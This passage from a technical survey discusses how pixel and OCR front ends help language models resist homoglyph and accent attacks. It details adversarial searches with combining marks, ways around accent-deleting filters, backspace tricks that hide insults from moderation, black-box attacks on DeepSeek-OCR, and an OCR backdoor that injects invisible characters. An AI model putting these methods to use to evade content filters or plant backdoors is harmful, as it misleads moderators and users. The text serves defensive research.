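Large models therefore still need some protection, especially for characters that can't be inferred from context, such as a digit in a sum. A table of confusable characters could probably convert many of those digits before the model received them, but the homework study did not try this.

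### Adding a picture encoder to an existing model

Training a large model from scratch on images would be expensive. Lotz, Setiawan and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Vocabulary Constraints with Pixel-level Fallback*, instead attached a small image encoder to language models that had already been trained. It works as follows:

1. The program splits the input into words and draws each word as a series of patches, 24 × 24 pixels in size. Each patch holds two characters and overlaps the next by one, so "Happy" becomes Ha, ap, pp and py.
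2. A Transformer with four layers and 92 million parameters processes the patches of each word, without using the words around it.
3. The encoder averages the results into one vector per word, and a linear layer converts that vector to the size of the language model's embeddings.
4. The language model takes these vectors in place of token embeddings and writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

The tokenizer still handles the instructions and the model's output, so the patches never have to line up with tokens. That alignment was the difficulty for the word-image decoder.

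The researchers first trained the encoder while keeping the language model fixed. They then trained both on the task, updating only a small set of weights added to the language model.

They aimed to help English-centred models with scripts that their tokenizers cover badly. The table shows results for translation into English with the smallest and largest of three models. The score is chrF++, which extends chrF by also counting matching words and word pairs. The times are relative to the same model with its ordinary tokenizer.

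| Model and source language | Tokenizer | Byte encoder | Pixel encoder | Training time | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M, Hindi | 53.2 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 1.74× | 0.96× |
| SmolLM2-360M, Russian | 53.9 | 55.0 | 56.0 | 1.76× | 0.98× |
| SmolLM2-360M, Thai | 36.5 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 1.75× | 0.61× |
| Phi-3-mini, Hindi | 57.3 | 59.5 | 60.9 | 1.18× | 0.36× |
| Phi-3-mini, Russian | 57.9 | 57.8 | 58.2 | 1.19× | 0.40× |
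| Phi-3-mini, Thai | 51.1 | 52.0 | 53.1 | 1.19× | 0.26× |

The byte encoder has the same design as the pixel encoder but reads bytes, so comparing the two separates the benefit of pictures from that of extra parameters. Using pictures instead of bytes added 0.4 to 3.6 points. The encoder is a large addition to a model with 360 million parameters but a small one to Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion. Generation became faster because each word takes one vector instead of several tokens. English words usually need one or two tokens, so generating English text would speed up much less.

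Lotz and colleagues also added a smaller version of the encoder to BERT and tested it on finding names in ten Indian languages. The average F1 score rose from 35.1 to 65.2, though multilingual BERT scored 70.9 without the encoder. BERT alone had replaced about 60% of the tokens with its unknown-token marker. Some look-alike characters trigger the same marker, so the encoder could help BERT with them too.

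The main experiments cover translation, topic classification and name finding, but don't test altered characters. The design suggests that "pay" would get the same vector with a Latin a or a Cyrillic а, provided every word goes through the encoder and the font draws the two letters alike.

The encoder can also process only non-ASCII text, leaving plain ASCII to the tokenizer. That would reduce computation on English but lose the protection, because the vector for "pay" would come from the embedding table, while the altered word, or at least its Cyrillic letter, would go to the encoder. In a test on mixed Hindi and English, a linear classifier perfectly separated the vectors from the two sources. Three attempts to align the two kinds of vectors did not improve translation. A language model might still learn to treat both spellings alike, but nothing in the reported training teaches it to.

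### Fitting a page into fewer tokens

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) use such a model to compress text. Suppose a page holds 1,000 text tokens, and the program draws it as an image of 640 × 640 pixels:

- Patches of 16 × 16 pixels divide the image into 40 × 40 = 1,600 pieces.
- Two convolutional layers reduce the number of pieces by a factor of 16, leaving 1,600 / 16 = 100 visual tokens.
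- The language model receives 100 vectors instead of 1,000, a compression ratio of 10.

Attention compares every position with every other, so the number of comparisons in each layer of the language model falls from about a million to 10,000. The image encoder, which has about 380 million parameters, adds computation of its own. Because of the compression, each visual token in this example has to hold as much text as ten subword tokens, whereas a patch in PIXEL holds roughly as much English as one.

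Wei and colleagues measured how accurately the model could turn the visual tokens back into text. They used 100 English pages and two image sizes:

| Text tokens on the page | Compression, 64 visual tokens | Precision, % | Compression, 100 visual tokens | Precision, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 10.5× | 96.5 | 6.7× | 98.5 |
| 800–900 | 13.2× | 83.8 | 8.5× | 96.8 |
| 1,000–1,100 | 16.5× | 79.3 | 10.6× | 91.5 |
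| 1,200–1,300 | 19.7× | 59.1 | 12.6× | 87.1 |

Precision stays near 97% up to a ratio of about 10 and falls to 59% near 20, although the longest group had only four pages. The pages contained ordinary text, so the results don't measure robustness to homoglyphs.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to questions about long documents in *Glyph*. They trained a vision-language model with about nine billion parameters on rendered text and used an automated search to choose the font, size and layout. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, the model scored 50.6 at an average compression ratio of 3.3, while the text model Qwen3-8B scored 47.5. Glyph processed input up to 4.8 times faster than the text model it builds on.

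The results on RULER, which mostly tests whether a model can find facts in a long text, depend heavily on image resolution:

| Resolution, dots per inch | Average compression | RULER score, % |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.0× | 72.2 |
| 96 | 2.2× | 91.2 |
| 120 | 1.2× | 94.7 |

Four open text models in the comparison scored between 86% and 89%. Glyph beat them only at the two higher resolutions, and at 120 dots per inch it saved hardly any tokens. The averages leave out a task with long random identifiers because vision-language models often misread them. Cheng and colleagues measured compression and accuracy but did not test resistance to look-alike characters.

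### Reading or guessing

Random identifiers are hard to read because a model cannot predict a blurred character from its neighbours. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much DeepSeek-OCR depends on such predictions. They rendered pages with four kinds of text: the original English, the English with two letters swapped in 10% of words, the English with absurd words in place of sensible ones, and random letters. The scores are precision in percent, averaged over all page lengths.

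| Visual tokens | Original | Swapped letters | Absurd words | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 88.0 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 95.2 | 88.1 | 91.6 | 42.1 |
| 256 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 97.3 | 61.7 |

Random letters reduced precision the most, and using more visual tokens helped only partly. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional OCR system with 70 million parameters, still reached 89.5% on them, so the letters must have been legible, though the two systems may not have worked at the same resolution.

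The loss from swapped letters is less worrying for a defense. DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "ayreadl" as "already", which is an error in a copying test but the right input for a translator or a toxicity filter. If the score counts whole words, correcting every altered word would lower it by about ten points, close to the loss with 64 visual tokens.

However, the model also changed words that were clear, turning "Squeaker" into "Square" and "rebound" into "rebroadcast", much as Gemini turned a 6-gallon jug into an 8-gallon one. A model that relies this heavily on expected text could replace the 6 even in a picture of the jug puzzle that showed it clearly. Page images may therefore lose much of the supposed advantage of pixels at high compression. Liang and colleagues did not test look-alikes from other scripts.

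*FocusVTC* (2026), which describes a later compression system, reports similar evidence for small type. In 5-point DejaVu Sans, the character error rate was 1.8% on news and reports but 64.7% on random text, so a test limited to ordinary prose would have missed nearly all of the weakness.

Page images also introduce confusion between ordinary letters. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) lists m and rn, d and cl, and w and vv among the English letters that look alike. Their code points differ, so a token model can always tell them apart. *FocusVTC* reports a separate test on passages rich in such sequences, with slightly fewer errors in DejaVu Sans than in Verdana. Switching to DejaVu Sans raised the system's LongBench score from 54.9 to 56.4. These tests, too, concern ordinary letters rather than substitutes from other scripts.

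### SeeTok and accented letters

*See the Text* (Xing, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did test altered characters. Its system, SeeTok, gives Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, a picture of its instructions. SeeTok compresses text less than DeepSeek-OCR does. A patch of 14 × 14 pixels holds about 1.1 text tokens, and the model merges four patches into one visual token, which therefore holds about 4.4 text tokens. On TriviaQA, a question-answering test, this compression cut computation by 70.5% and response time from 5.0 to 3.3 seconds.

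Even when the model could read a question in an image, it could not always answer it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original model scored 61.9% with text and 32.3% with images. Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 658,000 instructions drawn as images, which raised the image score to 52.5%.

Over five tests, SeeTok averages 37.8 and the original model with text input averages 37.3. The scores are this close because of one sentiment test, where SeeTok scored 44.4 and the text model 28.8. Without that test, the text model averages 39.4 and SeeTok 36.1. The text model had also not received fine-tuning comparable to SeeTok's. When the researchers fine-tuned both versions on the same 145,000 examples, the image version scored 32.8 on the sentiment test and the text version 30.0, while the text version stayed 13 points ahead on MMLU.

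SeeTok is less sensitive to font changes than PIXEL. After training with Noto Sans, its MMLU score was practically unchanged in other fonts, at 52.9% in Arial and 52.4% in Georgia. PIXEL lost about five points on sentiment analysis with a serif font. SeeTok's vision encoder had probably been trained on many fonts originally.

To test robustness, Xing and colleagues used the "easy" substitutions from the VIPER study, such as ĉ for c, at rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. SeeTok lost markedly less accuracy on MMLU than the original text model at every rate.

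However, SeeTok's accuracy before the attack is 9.4 points lower than the text model's. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so SeeTok can fall only 27.5 points before reaching that level, while the text model can fall 36.9. SeeTok would therefore show the smaller drop even if the attack reduced both models to guessing.

The comparison also doesn't include a text model given cleaned input. The rule-based recovery that worked against this attack in 2019 would probably bring the text model's score back to about 62%, well above SeeTok's score on unaltered questions.

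## Visual attacks on models that read rendered text

The easiest way to give an existing model visual input is to put an OCR program in front of it. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher and three colleagues did this for an English–French translation model whose translations their attacks had badly degraded, and it mostly worked. Two years later, the four and Jenny Blessing broke a similar front end by adding at most five accents to a sentence. The attack also broke the pixel-based translation model of 2021.

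### An OCR front end for an existing model

The 2021 defense processes each input in four steps:

1. A Python program applies the control characters. It removes text that backspaces would erase and puts reordered text into the order a reader would see.
2. A graphics library draws the result in Unifont, a font that covers a large part of Unicode.
3. Tesseract, an OCR program fine-tuned on Unifont, reads the image.
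4. The translation model receives the recovered text. It needs no retraining.

Boucher and colleagues ran 500 altered sentences through this pipeline for each of their four attacks. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and prevented most of the damage from homoglyphs.

Simple rules explain much of this success. The first step undoes deletions and reorderings before the program draws anything, and a filter could remove a standard list of invisible characters just as well. Only homoglyphs needed the OCR, which gave incomplete protection because Tesseract misread them more often than ordinary letters. Identical images should give identical readings, so Unifont must draw some homoglyphs differently from the letters they replace.

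A lookup table does not depend on how a font draws a character. Boucher and colleagues agree that a good table would work about as well as a good OCR program, but call building one "a daunting task" because Unicode is so large. But for this test, most of that work had already been done, since the attack took its homoglyphs from a list published by the Unicode Consortium.

The front end lowered the BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because Tesseract sometimes misread clean sentences. If that is a relative loss, a model that scored 40 would drop to about 37.5. The front end also adds a rendering step and a second model to every request. Boucher and colleagues warn that this may be too much overhead for some applications, though their discussion of the defense gives no running times.

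The test also favoured the defender, because the search had optimized the 500 sentences against the translation model alone. An attacker who knows about the OCR front end can run the search against the whole pipeline.

### Changing the picture by changing the text

An attacker who can submit only text cannot set pixel values directly, because the renderer produces the pixels from the characters. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher and colleagues work within this limit by using combining marks, such as circumflexes, dots and bars. Unicode allows these marks on almost any character, even in combinations that no language uses. The experiments used the 73 marks that the Arial Unicode font could draw.

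The attack uses differential evolution, as in *Bad Characters*, again with 32 candidates and ten rounds. Each candidate is now a list of five pairs (d, i), where d is a mark and i is its position in the text. A negative position leaves the mark out, so a candidate adds at most five marks. To change a candidate, the program picks three others, a, b and c, and computes a + F · (b − c), with F between 0.5 and 1. Each number in the old candidate has a 70% chance of being replaced by the corresponding new value. The search is run to lower the chrF score against a reference translation or, for classification, the probability of the correct label.

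A full search takes about 350 queries (32 + 10 × 32). A 50-character sentence has 73 × 50 = 3,650 ways to place one mark and roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ ways to place five. The search tries only a tiny fraction of these, so the damage it finds is a lower bound on what is possible.

Each mark changes only a few pixels, but the attacker chooses which ones. A short bar across an l, for example, makes it resemble a t. If the OCR program then outputs the wrong letter, the word may break into unfamiliar subword tokens, the problem the front end was meant to remove. The pixel-based translation model has no input tokenizer, but its windows overlap, so one mark can alter several consecutive vectors, and the model isn't trained to keep those changes small.

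The table gives the results. TrOCR is an OCR model from Microsoft. CANINE is a language model from Google that reads code points instead of subword tokens.

| System | Measure | Clean text | Up to five marks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR alone | edit distance | 0 | 12 | – |
| TrOCR, then English–French translation | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 | 60.3% |
| TrOCR, then toxicity classifier | accuracy, % | 87.6 | 31.8 | 63.7% |
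| Pixel-based German–English translation | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 | 57.7% |
| CANINE, question answering | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 | 92.6% |

Two marks were enough to push the toxicity classifier's accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing. The classifier erred in both directions, so an attacker could hide an insult or make a harmless comment look toxic.

The translation results are slightly worse than they look from the percentages. Even unrelated sentences in the same language share some short character sequences, so a useless translation still scores above zero on chrF.

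For TrOCR, the search counted the character edits between the model's output and the altered text, where each mark is a separate character. Even a model that read every letter correctly but dropped the marks would be five edits away. But the altered text is at most five edits from the clean sentence. An output 12 edits from the altered text is therefore at least seven from the clean sentence, so TrOCR must have misread letters as well as marks.

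CANINE had the largest loss, but it receives no images, so its result is not evidence about visual defenses. The paper's abstract mentions production models from Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Google. Boucher and colleagues ran these published models on their own machines and did not attack any online service.

### Could people still read it?

Boucher and colleagues surveyed 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all with at least a US high-school education. They discarded six identical low-quality responses, leaving 194 participants.

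The participants first retyped five short accented sentences without the accents. The paper reports accuracy for only three of them, between 93.3% and 97.9%. Most mistakes were similar words, such as "tube" for "tub".

They then marked which of 12 accented sentences were toxic. The classifier behind TrOCR had classified six correctly and six incorrectly. People averaged 97.0% on the sentences it got wrong and 94.8% on the others. For example, 93.8% recognized an accented version of "Your house is ugly, too" as toxic, but the classifier did not. The lowest human score, 80.4%, was for "this band sucks anyways", probably because people disagree about whether that is toxic.

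The researchers picked the sentences by hand, looking for short ones with fairly mild insults. The survey therefore shows that some readable sentences fool the classifier, but not what share of the 500 attacks on each system stayed readable. It also lacked a control group that read the same sentences without accents. The first task gave participants practice in ignoring accents, which may have helped them with the second.

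On the other hand, marks are harder to read past in short sentences. "Your house is ugly, too" has only 18 letters, so five marks are very noticeable. A long news sentence with five marks would be much easier to read.

### Ordinary accents and chosen ones

Salesky and colleagues had found that their visual translation model coped fairly well with Arabic vowel marks. That result and the collapse under five chosen marks are compatible, because the tests measure different things. The Arabic test added marks without consulting the model, so it measured average damage over ordinary text. The attack looks for the worst case:

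average damage = E[ℓ(x + δ)], worst damage = max ℓ(x + δ)

Here x is the sentence, δ is a set of added marks, and ℓ is the resulting loss in quality. The average is over marks as they normally occur, and the maximum is over every set of marks the attacker may add.

If one placement in a hundred ruins a translation, marks placed without regard to the model would ruin about 1% of sentences. An attacker who tried 350 random placements would find one that ruins the translation for 97% of sentences (1 − 0.99³⁵⁰). Differential evolution should do better than random trials because it builds on its best candidates.

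The two tests also used different languages, training data and scores. Boucher and colleagues don't report a run with five marks in random positions. Such a run would show how much of the loss comes from the search rather than from the marks themselves.

No one seems to have published an optimized attack on PIXEL or the models that followed it. Their robustness scores come from random alterations and fixed lists, the kind of test on which the visual translation model also did well. A good first experiment would be to add a single mark to a sentence. A 50-character sentence allows 3,650 such additions, so a program could try them all and report the exact worst case. Adding two marks gives about 6.7 million possibilities.

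### Deleting the marks

Deleting every character from U+0300 to U+036F before rendering removes the published attack, since all 73 of its marks lie in that range. Boucher and colleagues recommend this filter and write that it "fully mitigates this attack vector". They do not report testing it against an attacker who knows about it, and such an attacker can bypass it in several ways.

The filter does not change accented letters that have their own code point, such as ĝ (U+011D). A program can fix this by first converting the text to NFD, a standard Unicode form that splits such letters into letter and mark. The common forms NFC and NFKC instead merge a g and its mark into ĝ, so the filter cannot delete the mark if the text passes through either one first. Some letters, such as ø and ł, still do not split under NFD.

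The range also covers only the main block of combining marks, which holds 112 of the 256 that the paper counts across five Unicode blocks. Arial Unicode couldn't draw the other 144, but a font with wider coverage might. Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi have further marks in blocks of their own. A filter could delete every character Unicode classes as a nonspacing mark, but that would also delete some Hindi vowels.

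Accents also carry meaning in many languages that use the Latin alphabet. In German, "schon" means "already" and "schön" means "beautiful". In Vietnamese, "ma" is a ghost and "má" a mother. How much damage the filter does depends on what happens before it:

| Procedure | What an attacker can still use | Harm to ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Delete U+0300–U+036F | single-character accented letters, other blocks | little in French or German, which software usually stores as single characters |
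| Convert to NFD, then delete | other blocks, letters such as ø | turns "schön" into "schon" and Russian й into и |
| Convert to NFC, then delete | single-character accented letters, other blocks | removes some Yoruba tone marks, which have no single-character form |
| Convert to NFC, then allow only the letters of the expected language | that language's own accents | changes foreign names |

For an English toxicity filter, converting to NFD and deleting the marks has almost no downside, and rule-based recovery worked very well against simple accents in 2019. The last procedure suits a German or French translator better. An attacker could still swap "schon" for "schön", but that changes the meaning for human readers too.

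Once the program has removed the accents, an ordinary token model doesn't have to deal with them either, so the visual front end is useful mainly for look-alikes that no table lists. *When Vision Fails* tests only marks, but the same search could be run over those look-alikes instead, and deleting marks would not stop it.

### Training a model to ignore too much

Where a system has to keep accents, Boucher and colleagues suggest adversarial training, but they warn that it may cause excessive invariance, in which a model gives the same answer even when the meaning has changed. The attacks described so far exploit the opposite fault, in which a model reacts to changes that don't matter to a reader.

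Let S(x) be the set of altered versions of a text x used in training. Adversarial training asks the model f to satisfy

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

If S("schon") contains "schön", training teaches the model to translate "schön" ("beautiful") as "already". When one string belongs to the sets of two texts that need different answers, no model can give both. Look-alike characters can cause the same problem. Training a model to treat similar digits as equal might protect it from a few attacks, but it could no longer tell a 6-gallon jug from an 8-gallon one.

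Boucher and colleagues also worry that a model may learn to recognize characters that people can no longer read. An attacker could then send a message that the model can read but a human reviewer can't.

Good scores on clean text, like those Liu and colleagues report for their classifier, do not rule out this fault. Few English sentences depend on an accent, so a model could ignore accents and still score well. A better test would use pairs such as "schon" and "schön" and give credit only when the model gets both right. *When Vision Fails* includes no experiment with adversarial training, so the size of the risk for text models remains unknown. A developer could reduce the risk by training only with marks that the target language doesn't use.

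### The renderer as part of the model

Boucher and colleagues argue that developers should publish the rendering procedure along with the weights, because a visual model depends on its font, layout and image size. The tests of PIXEL also show this dependence.

A program that reads rendered text has to split a long text into pieces, because the image, or canvas, has a fixed size and shrinking the text to fit would make the letters too small. It then processes each piece and joins the results. In the paper's example, the phrase "uncharted backwaters of the" has to fit on several canvases. Cutting through a letter makes it unreadable, and cutting between letters inside "backwaters" separates them from neighbours that would help the model recognize the word. Cutting between words is probably best, though the program must then avoid mistaking the white space at the edge of a canvas for part of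 the text.

If the program makes these cuts at a fixed width, an attacker who knows the width can also add a few harmless characters before an insult so that a cut goes through it. Cutting between words prevents this in English but not in Chinese or Japanese, which do not put spaces between words. Boucher and colleagues did not test this attack.

The word-image model of Yang and colleagues avoids such cuts, but it scales each word to fit its image, so one extra visible character can shrink every other letter in the word.

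A more basic difficulty is that the model and the reader use different renderers, so strings that look alike on a reader's device may look different in the model's font. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues point out that text software from Apple, Microsoft and the GNOME project differs, and that programs sometimes display text containing direction controls in different orders.

Backspace characters could defeat the 2021 front end this way. Its first step erases whatever a backspace would delete, but web browsers generally leave that text in place. An attacker could post an insult followed by enough backspaces to erase it. The filter would receive a clean message, but readers would still see the insult. A website's filter therefore has to imitate the website's display. It could also reject backspaces, since Boucher and colleagues suspect that few applications have a legitimate use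 for them.

Hu and colleagues addressed part of the problem with MIXAR. Earlier pixel-based models relied on the fonts installed on each computer, and the software could switch to a default font without warning. MIXAR's renderer includes its own main font and three fallback fonts, and never uses the system's. It produces bit-identical images on every machine, so the model receives the same input in deployment as in testing. Those images can still differ from what readers see. Because the renderer is public, an attacker can also prepare an attack using exactly the images the model will receive.

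### When the attacker supplies the image

A service that accepts only text limits an attacker to shapes the font can draw. If it also accepts images, this limit disappears. A colour image of 640 × 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values, and an attacker can change each of them slightly. Filters that delete combining marks don't work on images, which contain no code points. Boucher and colleagues give the example of a legal team that prints accents into documents it has to disclose, so that the other side can read them but can't search them after scanning.

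Attacks on pixels predate the OCR defense. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) describes small changes to images that made an OCR system output text with a different meaning, which changed the results of programs that processed the text. Modern OCR reads letters in sequence, so pasting in altered pictures of single letters did not work, and the attack had to alter whole words at once. It also used the OCR model's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output. An attacker can compute these only with access to the model.

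A dictionary or a language model can often repair small errors in the output. In *Towards Irreversible Attack*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) identified this as a weakness of earlier attacks on systems that read text in photographs, because those attacks changed only a few characters. They designed a search to cause errors that these tools can't repair.

Attackers can make some misleading images without any search. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) describes tests that used Chinese characters and English words cut up, recombined and overlaid so that people could still read them. Vision-language models that did well on clean text did far worse on these images and often gave unrelated answers. An ordinary text renderer doesn't cut characters in half, so attackers couldn't produce most of these images through a service that accepts only text.

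With access to nothing but the output text, a pixel attack is much harder. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tried this on DeepSeek-OCR, the model that compresses pages into visual tokens. Their program measures how similar the model's output is to a chosen text, using a loss L between 0 and 1. It then adds random noise uᵢ to the whole image, subtracts the same noise, and compares the two losses. Averaging over q noise patterns gives an estimate of the gradient:

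g = (1/q) Σ [L(x + h·uᵢ) − L(x − h·uᵢ)] / (2h) · uᵢ

where x is the current image and h sets the strength of the noise. Each step needs 2q + 1 queries, however large the image is. The program moves the pixels in the direction that lowers L, but never further than a fixed small distance from their original values.

The only results so far are from a pilot. On some of DeepSeek's demonstration pages, the attack made the model repeat itself, stop early or output parts of its prompt. In the formal test, the attack succeeded on none of the nine completed pages. Success required the similarity to the original output to fall to 5% or less, a criterion so strict that an attack could remove half of a page's text and still count as a failure. Attempts to make the model output a text of the attacker's choice also failed. One obstacle is that the pipeline saves each image as a JPEG before reading it,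 which can erase small changes. However, DeepSeek-OCR's weights are public, so a real attacker could compute gradients directly instead of estimating them from the output.

An OCR model from an untrusted source may also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into it. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes a backdoor that works through invisible characters. When an image contains a certain small pattern, the model transcribes the words correctly but adds these characters to the output. A person checking the output sees nothing wrong, but the next program receives the kind of altered text that the 2021 front end removes. Deleting invisible characters after the OCR step as well as before it would prevent this.
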